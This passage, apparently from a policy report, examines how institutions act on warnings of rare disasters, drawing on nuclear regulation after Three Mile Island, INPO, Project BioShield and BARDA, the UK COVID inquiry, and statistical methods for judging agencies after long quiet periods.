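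Experiments suggest the same. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues reported in 2001 that people in a discussion produced more original thoughts when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. This may not apply to the Israeli unit, because a laboratory discussion is very different from an intelligence service and the unit's head evidently believed what he wrote.

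A permanent critic can avoid some of this by giving probabilities. If the unit usually puts the chance of a major attack in the next month at 2 per cent and then writes 30 per cent, readers can see that this memo differs from its routine objections. Over the years, they could also check how accurate its estimates had been. An office with official permission to disagree still helps the officer who would otherwise stay silent, which may be the best argument for having such an office.

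### Terms, budgets and a duty to reply

Fixed terms are meant to protect the adviser more than the agency, so Lewis's weak result does not count heavily against them. An official who can't easily lose her job has less reason to soften a finding. Fixed terms now offer less protection in the United States, because since 2025 President Trump has dismissed members of several bodies before their terms ended. The evidence for protected budgets is stronger, but someone other than the people receiving the advice has to provide the money. The Office of Technology Assessment was protected from presidents, but Congress, which it advised, ended its funding.

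Independence can also reduce advisers' influence, because leaders tend to listen to people they chose. Killian got the U-2 approved because Eisenhower trusted him, and no statute could have created that trust. Making the American AI testing centre more independent would involve the same trade-off. A government can reduce the problem by having both a protected office that keeps watch for decades and temporary panels that a president appoints and wants to hear from.

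Requiring officials to reply to independent advice takes relatively few resources. In 1955 agencies had to answer the Killian panel in writing, and the president's council then discussed the answers. Nothing in the reports from Israel suggests that anyone who received the papers of September 2023 had to do the same. A compulsory reply could easily become a formality, with an official writing "noted" at the bottom of the page. It would be harder to fake if the official had to state what evidence would change his mind. Someone who wrote that Hamas was deterred would have had to describe what Hamas would do if it were not, and the description would surely have included rehearsing the invasion plan.

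## Regulating the people who hold the technology

Unlike an adviser, a regulator with the power to close companies down can't be ignored, but the companies it oversees hold most of the information it needs. Nuclear power provides more than seventy years of evidence on this problem, beginning when the US government owned the whole technology.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the bombs, factories and secrets from the Army in January 1947. Congress supervised the AEC through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house. This was the committee where McMahon confronted the CIA's director over the Soviet bomb in 1949.

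The United States also proposed international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, starting with uranium mines. It would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and refused to give up its veto. It was also developing a bomb, and the plan would have made it stop while only the United States had one. The UN's atomic commission endorsed the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto in the Security Council was certain and the plan failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has inspectors but does not own the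 facilities they inspect.

In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly and let private companies own reactors, partly because officials feared that countries short of energy would turn to Moscow if it offered them reactors first. The AEC had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. The NRC's own historians, Walker and Wellock (2010), judge in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these jobs proved incompatible within one agency. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." The next year the AEC approved an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, near Detroit, although its panel of outside safety experts had reservations. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming anyone.

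By then utilities were ordering reactors faster than the AEC could review them. They bought four in 1965 and 31 in 1967, many of them several times larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent and its caseload by about 600 per cent, so the caseload per employee more than quadrupled.

A large reactor keeps producing a lot of heat after it shuts down. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if the core of a large reactor melted, the containment building might not hold it, so public safety depended on the emergency cooling system. Experiments in late 1970 and early 1971 suggested that this system might fail. In a model with a core nine inches long, about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak and never reached the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was only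 a warning. But the AEC tried to withhold the results, even from the Joint Committee, while the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new type of reactor. When the AEC finally held public hearings, they lasted 135 days and revealed that its own experts disagreed.

In July 1971 a federal court added to the damage by ruling, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery" of it. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight its battles, but distrust continued. Nuclear power's critics wanted an independent regulator, and Nixon wanted an agency that could license plants faster. In 1974 Congress responded to both demands by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and moving the AEC's other work to a separate energy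 agency. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) treats this as part of the break-up of a close alliance between the electricity companies, the AEC and the Joint Committee, which Congress abolished in 1977.

### The warnings before Three Mile Island

The NRC no longer had to promote nuclear power, but it was still bad at using what engineers already knew. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank whose water level operators used to judge how much water was in the reactor's cooling system. With the valve open, pressure fell, some of the water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. Operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps. There was no damage, because the reactor was running at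 only 9 per cent power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that several people had understood the danger. In *A Little Background*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, Devanney also cites an earlier memo from inside Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed both reactors.

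| Who raised the problem | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | November 1977 | The department that wrote operators' instructions replied that the operators had done the right thing |
| An NRC official | January 1978 | The NRC told no plant owners |
| A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | February 1978 | The warning "fell between the cracks" |
| An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company | April 1978 | Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and told no customers |

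The senior engineer had written that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, uncover the core. This happened at Three Mile Island, at full power, on 28 March 1979. Operators cut the flow of emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

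Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company hadn't told its customers. One had stuck at Three Mile Island itself a year earlier. The owners responded by installing an indicator light, but it showed only that a signal had gone to the valve telling it to close, and it misled the operators during the accident. The President's Commission also found that the plant gave its staff one two-hour class a year on what had gone wrong elsewhere.

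Regulators also had a forecast. An AEC study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, had calculated that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks that dominated licensing reviews, and could have the same consequences. By its figures, American reactors should have been expected to have an accident like the one at Three Mile Island within their combined 400 or so years of operation. Critics had attacked the study for making nuclear power look too safe, and in January 1979 the NRC, which had made no systematic use of the calculations, withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

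### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Kemeny commission's first recommendation was that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government rules. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every American company operating or building a nuclear plant had joined.

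The best short account of INPO's methods is by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Teams of about 20 people inspected each of 66 sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected, which government agencies usually can't do.

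INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the heads of the 26 member companies and read out every grade. A chief executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1. A 5 would have shut the plant, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. The grades also affected insurance premiums, because the companies' mutual insurer could see them and charged well-run plants less. The insurer would probably have dropped a company that left INPO.

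INPO also sent lessons from events at one plant to all the others, without naming the plant, something Babcock & Wilcox had failed to do. The NRC set up its own office to review operating reports, and since 1979 it has run a programme that measures how close each event came to an accident. Its analysts take what failed as given and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. They count an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million.

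Suppose, as an invented example, that operators misread the gauge in one of every five stuck-valve events, and that in one of every ten misreadings nobody corrects them in time. Each stuck valve then has a 2 per cent chance of leading to disaster, and the chance that at least one of nine does so is about 17 per cent (1 − 0.98⁹). An office that had counted the nine stuck valves would have had a reason to act before any accident happened. Calculating from small failures is one of the few useful ways to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, but it works only if plants report those failures honestly.

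In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. More inspections, meetings and letters did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a plan for reopening, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission regards this as the moment when INPO proved its power, although INPO had complained for more than two years before the government closed the plant.

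### Shutdowns before and after

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) provides the best measurements. It covers 47 American reactors from 1976 to 1991, through 5,349 operating periods, and estimates the risk that each period would end in an unplanned shutdown. Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a scram, an emergency stop that strains the equipment and can lead to other failures. The risk estimates in the last column adjust for how recently a plant had refuelled and how long it had been shut down before restarting. The middle columns are calculated from the average length of an operating period and the mix of shutdowns.

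| Period | Average run | Unplanned shutdowns per reactor, per year of running | Of these, scrams | Adjusted risk (1976–79 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 26 days | about 10 | about 7 | 100 |
| 1980–85 | 33 days | about 7.5 | about 5.6 | 80 |
| 1986–91 | 53 days | about 4.2 | about 2.6 | 51 |

The improvement was large, and greatest among the riskiest reactors. Twelve of the 15 riskiest improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 safest, and none got significantly worse. Very bad records tend to move closer to average by chance alone, which could explain some of this difference, but this effect can't halve the average for the whole group.

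It's much harder to say who deserves the credit. Reactors often run better as their staff gain experience, but those gains usually slow after about ten years, and here they sped up. This points to the reforms after the accident, many of which took years to complete. For example, the industry had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. But over the same period the NRC was tightening its rules, putting at least two resident inspectors at each site and closing badly run plants. Since every company joined INPO almost at once, researchers also have no non-members to compare with members. David and colleagues credit the NRC and the industry jointly, but don't settle exactly how much their efforts contributed.

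Shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety. The reactor with the lowest risk by this measure in 1976–79 was Three Mile Island's Unit 1, which had the same valve flaw as the damaged Unit 2. The two Peach Bottom reactors showed no significant improvement by 1991, so the effect of INPO's most famous intervention is hard to see in the figures.

Reactor sales later gave economists a better comparison for studying incentives. From the late 1990s, companies with regulated prices sold about half of American reactors to independent producers, which lost money whenever a plant stood idle. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at the sold reactors relative to the others, although some policymakers had feared it would decline. Hausman notes elsewhere that the estimates are noisy because unsafe events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation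 and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in this kind of research and found much smaller and less significant effects. The profit motive evidently didn't ruin safety while INPO and the NRC were both overseeing the plants, but it's doubtful that it improved safety much.

Davis-Besse was the worst counterexample. In March 2002 workers there discovered that acid leaking from cracked tubes had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes it as the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The discovery came after the NRC had let the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, postpone an inspection. The shared reports had reached the plant, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy admitted that its staff had failed to apply what the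 industry knew about the acid. They knew that tubes would crack eventually but expected to see it at older plants first. The NRC replied that the company had treated an unlikely event as an impossible one, a mistake the NRC had come close to making itself.

### Why the companies policed each other

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, considers it a surprising success. His title describes the companies' motive. Before the accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself", but afterwards they understood that one badly run plant could bring down the industry. Devanney thinks insurance mattered most, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, made every reactor owner help pay for an accident at any plant. That gave owners a reason to care, but in 1979 the law limited each reactor's share to $5 million, while the accident was expected to cost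 at least $1 billion. A political decision to close the remaining reactors would have cost the companies far more.

Companies that fear for a shared reputation do not always create a body like INPO. American offshore oil companies were in the same position, but they left safety standards to the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied for them. Industry officials told the commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill that the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. The commission urged the industry to keep any new safety body separate from the institute, but in 2011 the industry put its Center for Offshore Safety there.

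Self-policing without a firm regulator behind it has done even worse. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it fundamentally flawed.

The electricity companies had other advantages. There were few of them, they ran a small number of reactor types at fixed sites, and most had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing a visitor from another company how they worked. Oil companies worried about revealing trade secrets and breaking competition law, and AI companies would have even more reason to worry. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style control could suit AI if it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments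 can monitor.

Chief executives could be frank because INPO's grades were secret, but the secrecy also kept the public, including people living near a plant, from knowing how it was graded. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, questioned whether industry-paid inspectors could be impartial. INPO did report serious problems to the NRC, which could close a plant, and met its officials four times a year.

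### Did the regulator slow nuclear power?

Licensing became much slower. Benson finds that a construction permit took an average of 14 months before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, 40 months for applications already under review at the time, and 33 months for later ones. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts went from application to operation in four years and cost about $39 million. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, took 17 years and cost more than $6 billion. Seabrook was much larger, but it still cost about five times as much per unit of capacity, adjusted for inflation.

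The NRC was only partly responsible. State governments and protesters fought Seabrook for years, interest rates rose, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had forecast. The last order for a new plant in that period came in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island.

Slower reviews may have made reactors somewhat safer. Benson reports that a reactor whose operating licence took 1 per cent longer had about 0.4 per cent fewer reported incidents. By that estimate, a reactor whose review took twice as long would have about 24 per cent fewer. Most of the incidents were minor, and although Benson allowed for each reactor's age and technical features, he doesn't claim that the longer reviews caused the difference.

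Critics also argue that rules can make plants more dangerous. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), pointed out that every added device interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that create new hazards. The indicator light at Three Mile Island is an example, although the owners chose to add it. Regulation also continues to cost money after a plant is licensed. American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) put the regulatory burden at $60 million a year for the average plant. The forum generally favours lighter regulation, and its figure doesn't subtract what the rules save. Fewer breakdowns saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity at the 27 reactors that David and colleagues found had become significantly more reliable.

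Congress has since moved back towards Libby's view. A 2024 law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who had four years of his term left.

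## Tying warnings to money and authority

Before Three Mile Island, the engineers who understood the stuck-valve problem could write memos but had no power to change the operators' instructions. Public health officials have often been in a similar position. They have warned about epidemics and biological attacks for decades, and the results of those warnings have depended largely on whether anyone had money and legal powers ready.

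### A guaranteed buyer

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government wanted vaccines and treatments for diseases that hardly anyone catches. Drug companies had little reason to develop them, since the only large customer would be the government, buying for its emergency stockpile. Congress set aside $5.593 billion for ten years of purchases, and in July 2004 it passed the Project BioShield Act to govern the spending.

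According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*, the government could promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price up to eight years before delivery, a limit later raised to ten. A company could earn up to half the money early by reaching agreed milestones, and the rest only on delivery. The contracts covered only threats that the Department of Homeland Security had formally judged serious enough to affect national security. The act also let the health secretary authorise unapproved products in an emergency.

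An invented example shows why a company might want such a promise. Suppose finishing a vaccine costs $300 million and one attempt in three succeeds. A company then needs $900 million in sales from a success to break even on average. A guaranteed order of that size makes the attempt worthwhile, and the government pays nothing if it fails. But a small company may be unable to raise $300 million for a project that will probably fail. If the government pays half the development cost, the order can shrink to $450 million. The government pays $300 million on average either way, but when it shares the development cost, it loses $150 million whenever a product fails.

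The first BioShield contract relied almost entirely on the government's purchase order. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small company, $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. The vaccine was still at an early stage, and in December 2006 the department cancelled the contract because VaxGen had missed a milestone. The government lost only about $2 million, but two years had passed without a new vaccine. GAO told the Senate in 2007 that doses of the older vaccine in the stockpile would start to expire the following year.

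That December Congress also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay for the costly stage between laboratory research and a nearly finished product. It also runs the BioShield purchases, so the same officials can support a drug's development and then buy it. The purchases totaled about $3.3 billion in the first ten years.

| Threat | Money committed, 2004–13 | Main purchases |
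|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | $1.45 billion | 29 million doses of the existing vaccine, and two treatments |
| Smallpox | $1.1 billion | 24 million doses of a vaccine for people who cannot safely take the older one, and an antiviral drug |
| Botulism | $476 million | 200,000 doses of antitoxin |
| Radiation | $235 million | Drugs that help blood cells recover or remove radioactive particles |
| Nerve agents | $58 million | A drug that stops seizures |

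Congress cancelled or moved the remaining $2.3 billion. About $1.8 billion of that went to BARDA's own development work, a sensible use, but the change showed companies that a ten-year fund was less secure than it looked. From 2014, Congress approved the money one year at a time, starting with $255 million. Developers objected that investors and managers were more willing to back a product when the money to buy it was already set aside.

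Governments also have to replace stockpiled supplies as they expire. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread in the United States in May 2022, the smallpox vaccine worked against it, but most of the doses bought under BioShield had expired, and the national stockpile held only about 2,400 usable ones.

### Eleven months to a vaccine

In 2014, the official list of threats that BioShield contracts covered did not include any coronavirus. BARDA could still respond to COVID-19 because Congress had also made it responsible for pandemic flu and new infectious diseases, but it did not have enough money. Congress provided at least $3.5 billion for BARDA on 27 March 2020, eleven weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Three days later BARDA committed $456 million to Johnson & Johnson, and on 16 April it promised up to $483 million to Moderna, whose early work DARPA had helped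 to fund. In May the White House put the vaccine effort under Operation Warp Speed, which the health and defence departments jointly ran.

| Developer | US commitments by mid-August 2020 | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | About $2.5 billion | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | About $1.5 billion | February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
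| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion | None |
| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | None |

These commitments total about $11 billion, and two of the six vaccines never reached American patients. The government expected some to fail. It paid companies to start manufacturing before they had trial results, so that successful vaccines would be available at once. Pfizer took no American development money, only an order for 100 million doses, payable on delivery. Moderna took both development money and an order. The government authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines a week apart, using emergency powers that Congress first created in the BioShield Act.

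BARDA's contribution is clearest in manufacturing and in how quickly it signed contracts. It had experienced staff and legal powers it could use the same day. It deserves less credit for the science, because government researchers had been studying coronavirus vaccines since the SARS and MERS outbreaks of 2003 and 2012, and Germany also funded BioNTech.

BARDA's standby factories did much worse. In 2012 the health department signed contracts for three centres to make vaccines in an emergency. In March 2021 workers at one of them, a Baltimore plant run by Emergent BioSolutions, contaminated as many as 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients of AstraZeneca's. A factory that rarely makes anything is unlikely to perform well when it suddenly has to make a lot. GAO's *Medical Countermeasure Development*, a review of the three centres, recommended that the department systematically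 assess the known risks before building a replacement, and the department agreed.

### Britain wrote its lessons down

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs Britain's official inquiry into COVID-19, found that the country was ill prepared for a pandemic, although in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely regarded it as one of the best prepared. In *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), she traced what officials did with the warnings they received.

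In February 2016, a British exercise called Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that had spread through South Korean hospitals the year before. Participants drew up 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a briefing on how South Korea had responded. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the briefing. Meanwhile, South Korea built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and used it in January 2020.

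In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a flu pandemic. Its report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". When ministers discussed pandemic flu the following February, the minutes did not mention that conclusion, but ministers set up a board to work through the exercise's 22 lessons. The board fell two years behind, partly because officials moved to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union. By June 2020, 14 of the lessons were still incomplete.

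Michael Gove and Oliver Dowden, both ministers at the time, defended the shift in priorities. Dowden told the inquiry that it had made Britain "match fit", since the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to pandemic work. The government had also learned more about medical supply chains. Hallett accepted that the shift had benefits, but noted that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway.

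Testing suffered as a result. Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity, according to *UK Covid Inquiry*, Hits Radio's summary of the inquiry's November 2026 report on testing. Widespread community testing stopped by March, when policymakers most needed to know how fast the virus was spreading.

Protective equipment is a more instructive case because Britain had spent money on it in advance. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) describes a stockpile designed for 15 weeks of flu and only for hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. England's share was in a single warehouse in Merseyside. In January 2020 it held 3.8 million high-grade masks, of which officials expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April. In June 2019 an expert committee had recommended buying 20 million gowns, but the buying didn't start until February 2020. Until then,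 the only gowns in the stockpile were a small number in Northern Ireland.

The government also had standby contracts with suppliers, and inspectors checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver. The company that managed the contracts activated them on 31 January 2020, the day after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. But the suppliers failed to deliver, because most of the equipment came from China and other governments wanted it at the same time. With no backup plan, the British governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment in a frantic market and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

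GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on governing new technology, separates failures to detect a threat from failures to act on one, and classes COVID-19 as a failure to detect. There was real uncertainty in early 2020, especially about whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. But the gaps in British testing and equipment had been on official lists for years, so they fit better among the failures to act. Hallett believes that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on the lessons. This is probably right about equipment and laboratories, but less certain overall, because Cygnus covered only flu and finishing its list would have improved Britain's plan for a different disease.

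Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of every exercise and, within six months, a plan stating who will do what. She also wants a permanent independent body to advise on emergencies. Naming the person responsible is the cheapest of these changes and most directly addresses the failure after Exercise Alice, but that person also needs a budget.

### What standby capacity is worth

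Finance ministers reasonably object that most of the capacity these budgets pay for will sit idle. Whether it is worth paying for depends mainly on how likely the event is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that standby laboratories, factories and stocks cost $2 billion a year and would save $200 billion in a severe pandemic. If the chance of one is 2 per cent a year, the expected saving is 0.02 × $200 billion, or $4 billion a year, twice the cost. At 0.5 per cent it is $1 billion, half the cost. The last column shows the result if the capacity works only half the time, as VaxGen, the Baltimore plant and the British contracts suggest it might.

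| Yearly chance | Expected saving a year | Gain after the $2 billion cost | Gain if the capacity works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4 billion | $2 billion | None |
| 1% | $2 billion | None | –$1 billion |
| 0.5% | $1 billion | –$1 billion | –$1.5 billion |

Nobody can easily tell a 2 per cent yearly chance of attack from a 0.5 per cent chance by waiting. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might cut BioShield because no such attack had happened since 2001. But ten years without an attack are 82 per cent likely if the yearly chance is 2 per cent, and 95 per cent likely if it is 0.5 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally plausible should lower the probability they give the higher rate only from 50 to 46 per cent. A politician who has paid $20 billion over those years for no visible benefit may find that hard to accept.

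Building capacity that serves several threats can improve the return. If four different diseases each have a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking out, and the same laboratories and factories would save $200 billion in an outbreak of any of them, the chance of at least one outbreak is about 2 per cent and the investment is worthwhile again. Unlike a stockpile of anthrax vaccine, testing laboratories can be used against several threats, as can a method of making vaccines that needs only a new genetic sequence for each virus.

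### The mRNA cancellations

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is such a method. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. In May his department had already cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccines.

Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and said the money would go to other kinds of vaccine. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Syra Madad, a specialist in preparing for epidemics, calls the decision a dangerous reversal that puts millions of lives at risk. Kennedy has a point about infection, since protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months, but protection against severe illness lasted much longer. The case for standby capacity rests mostly on how quickly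 a manufacturer can produce a new vaccine, and older methods based on whole viruses usually take longer to adapt.

The technology has kept developing without BARDA's projects. The Food and Drug Administration has since approved the first mRNA flu vaccine, as reported in CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*. BARDA still funds another kind of broad protection, antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses. In August 2026 it raised a prize for these drugs from $100 million to $150 million and gave nine teams $2.5 million each, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). Britain published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. Hallett thinks it is a good start but that more needs to be done.

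### Fixed triggers and leaders' decisions

A person or a rule still has to release money set aside for an emergency. A trigger fixed in advance releases it when a stated condition is met, such as a WHO declaration or a certain number of deaths. This saves time and spares leaders the risk of embarrassment, but the trigger can respond to the wrong thing.

In June 2009 the WHO declared a flu pandemic, which activated contracts that Britain and other European governments had signed with vaccine makers years earlier. Britain had reserved enough vaccine for two doses per person. The flu proved mild and had less effect than a typical winter's flu, and Britain had to negotiate its way out of much of the order. The trigger had depended on how widely the virus spread, not on how many people it killed.

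A trigger can also be too strict. In 2017 the World Bank created a fund, backed partly by investors, to send money quickly to poor countries in an epidemic. Its rules required deaths in more than one country, among other conditions, before the investors' money could be released. Ebola killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, but none of that money was released because the disease barely crossed the border. The fund did pay about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, after a twelve-week waiting period. The bank later dropped the scheme.

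Leaders can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but they also sometimes act on false alarms or wait too long. In 1976 a new flu killed one soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme that December after some recipients developed a rare paralysis. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. Leaders who remember such an episode may wait too long the next time, just as Israel's commanders discounted Elazar in October 1973 because he had seemed wrong in May. Past false alarms don't change a fixed trigger unless the people who wrote it abolish it.

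Whether an alert should trigger action automatically or go to a leader first depends on what the first step costs. Suppose, in another invented example, that expanding test production costs $50 million and would save $5 billion in a real pandemic. It is worth doing if more than one alert in a hundred is real, so a sensitive automatic trigger makes sense. If ordering vaccine for everyone costs $5 billion and would save $50 billion, more than one alert in ten has to be real, and a leader should probably look at the evidence first. Ford's government treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision. It could have made the doses, stored them, and waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating anyone.

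## Judging whether an institution worked

Ford's vaccination programme looks foolish because no pandemic came in 1976. If the new flu had spread, the same decision on the same evidence would probably have earned him a strong reputation. Judging an institution by a single event rewards luck. Most bodies that governments create after technological surprises deal with rare events, so evaluators need a method that depends less on chance.

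Evaluators should first state the outcome they are judging, since "worked" can mean anything from anticipating an event to merely surviving. They should then estimate what would have happened without the institution. Next, they can look for predictions or detections recorded before the answer was known, counting misses and false alarms as carefully as successes. Finally, they should add up the money spent and any harm done, including unintended side effects.

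The Air Force office that found the first Soviet nuclear test does well at every step. Its job was to detect such tests, and without it Washington might have gone on believing the CIA's forecast. The detection can be dated, outsiders confirmed it, and each earlier false alarm required only some flying and laboratory work.

Bodies that try to prevent something are much harder to judge, because a success leaves nothing to date or count.

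### Twenty quiet years

Suppose a government sets up an agency after an attack, and twenty years pass without another. If the risk of an attack is p each year, independent of other years, the chance of twenty quiet years is (1 − p)²⁰. When p is 14 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the quiet period is compatible with any yearly risk from zero to about 14 per cent, which is roughly one attack every seven years.

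Surgeons face the same problem when they report no deaths from a new operation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after n cases without a disaster, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. This rule is reliable for more than 30 cases, so it is slightly off for twenty years without an attack, where it gives a yearly risk of up to 15 per cent. Even after a century without an attack, the yearly risk could still be as high as 3 per cent.

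The evidence about the agency itself is weaker still, for the same reason that we could learn little about BioShield from ten years without a biological attack. Someone who began undecided about whether the agency had cut the yearly risk from 4 per cent to 2 should be only about 60 per cent sure of it after the twenty years. She would need about 143 quiet years to be 95 per cent sure.

Quiet periods are more useful for refuting alarming forecasts. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year, a forecast John Mueller and Mark Stewart recall in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018). If he was right, the chance of no such explosion in the next eleven years was 0.8¹¹, or about 9 per cent.

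The 14 per cent figure is also easy to misuse. It is the highest risk that fits the record, so a minister who budgeted for it out of caution would probably overspend. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends combining the empty record with everything else the analyst knows, such as how often similar events happened earlier or elsewhere.

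### What homeland security would have to prevent

Nobody can observe how many attacks American security spending has stopped. Mueller and Stewart (2011) therefore asked in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* how many it would have to stop to be worth the money. They counted an extra $75 billion a year since 2001 in federal, state and local spending, including intelligence, but left out private spending, airport delays and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

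In their formula, the yearly benefit is the number of attacks that would otherwise succeed, times the loss from each, times the share of the risk that the spending removes. They assumed that older defences and a more watchful public removed 50 per cent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent. For attacks that each do $100 million of damage, the break-even number of attacks is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year.

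Mueller and Stewart's summary overstates their case by describing 1,667 as the number of attacks the extra spending would have to prevent. That figure is the number of attacks that would succeed without the extra spending, which would stop 45 per cent of them, or 750. Their later article, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), makes this distinction. The table uses loss estimates from both articles.

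| Type of attack | Loss from each | Attacks that would otherwise succeed | Attacks the extra money must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
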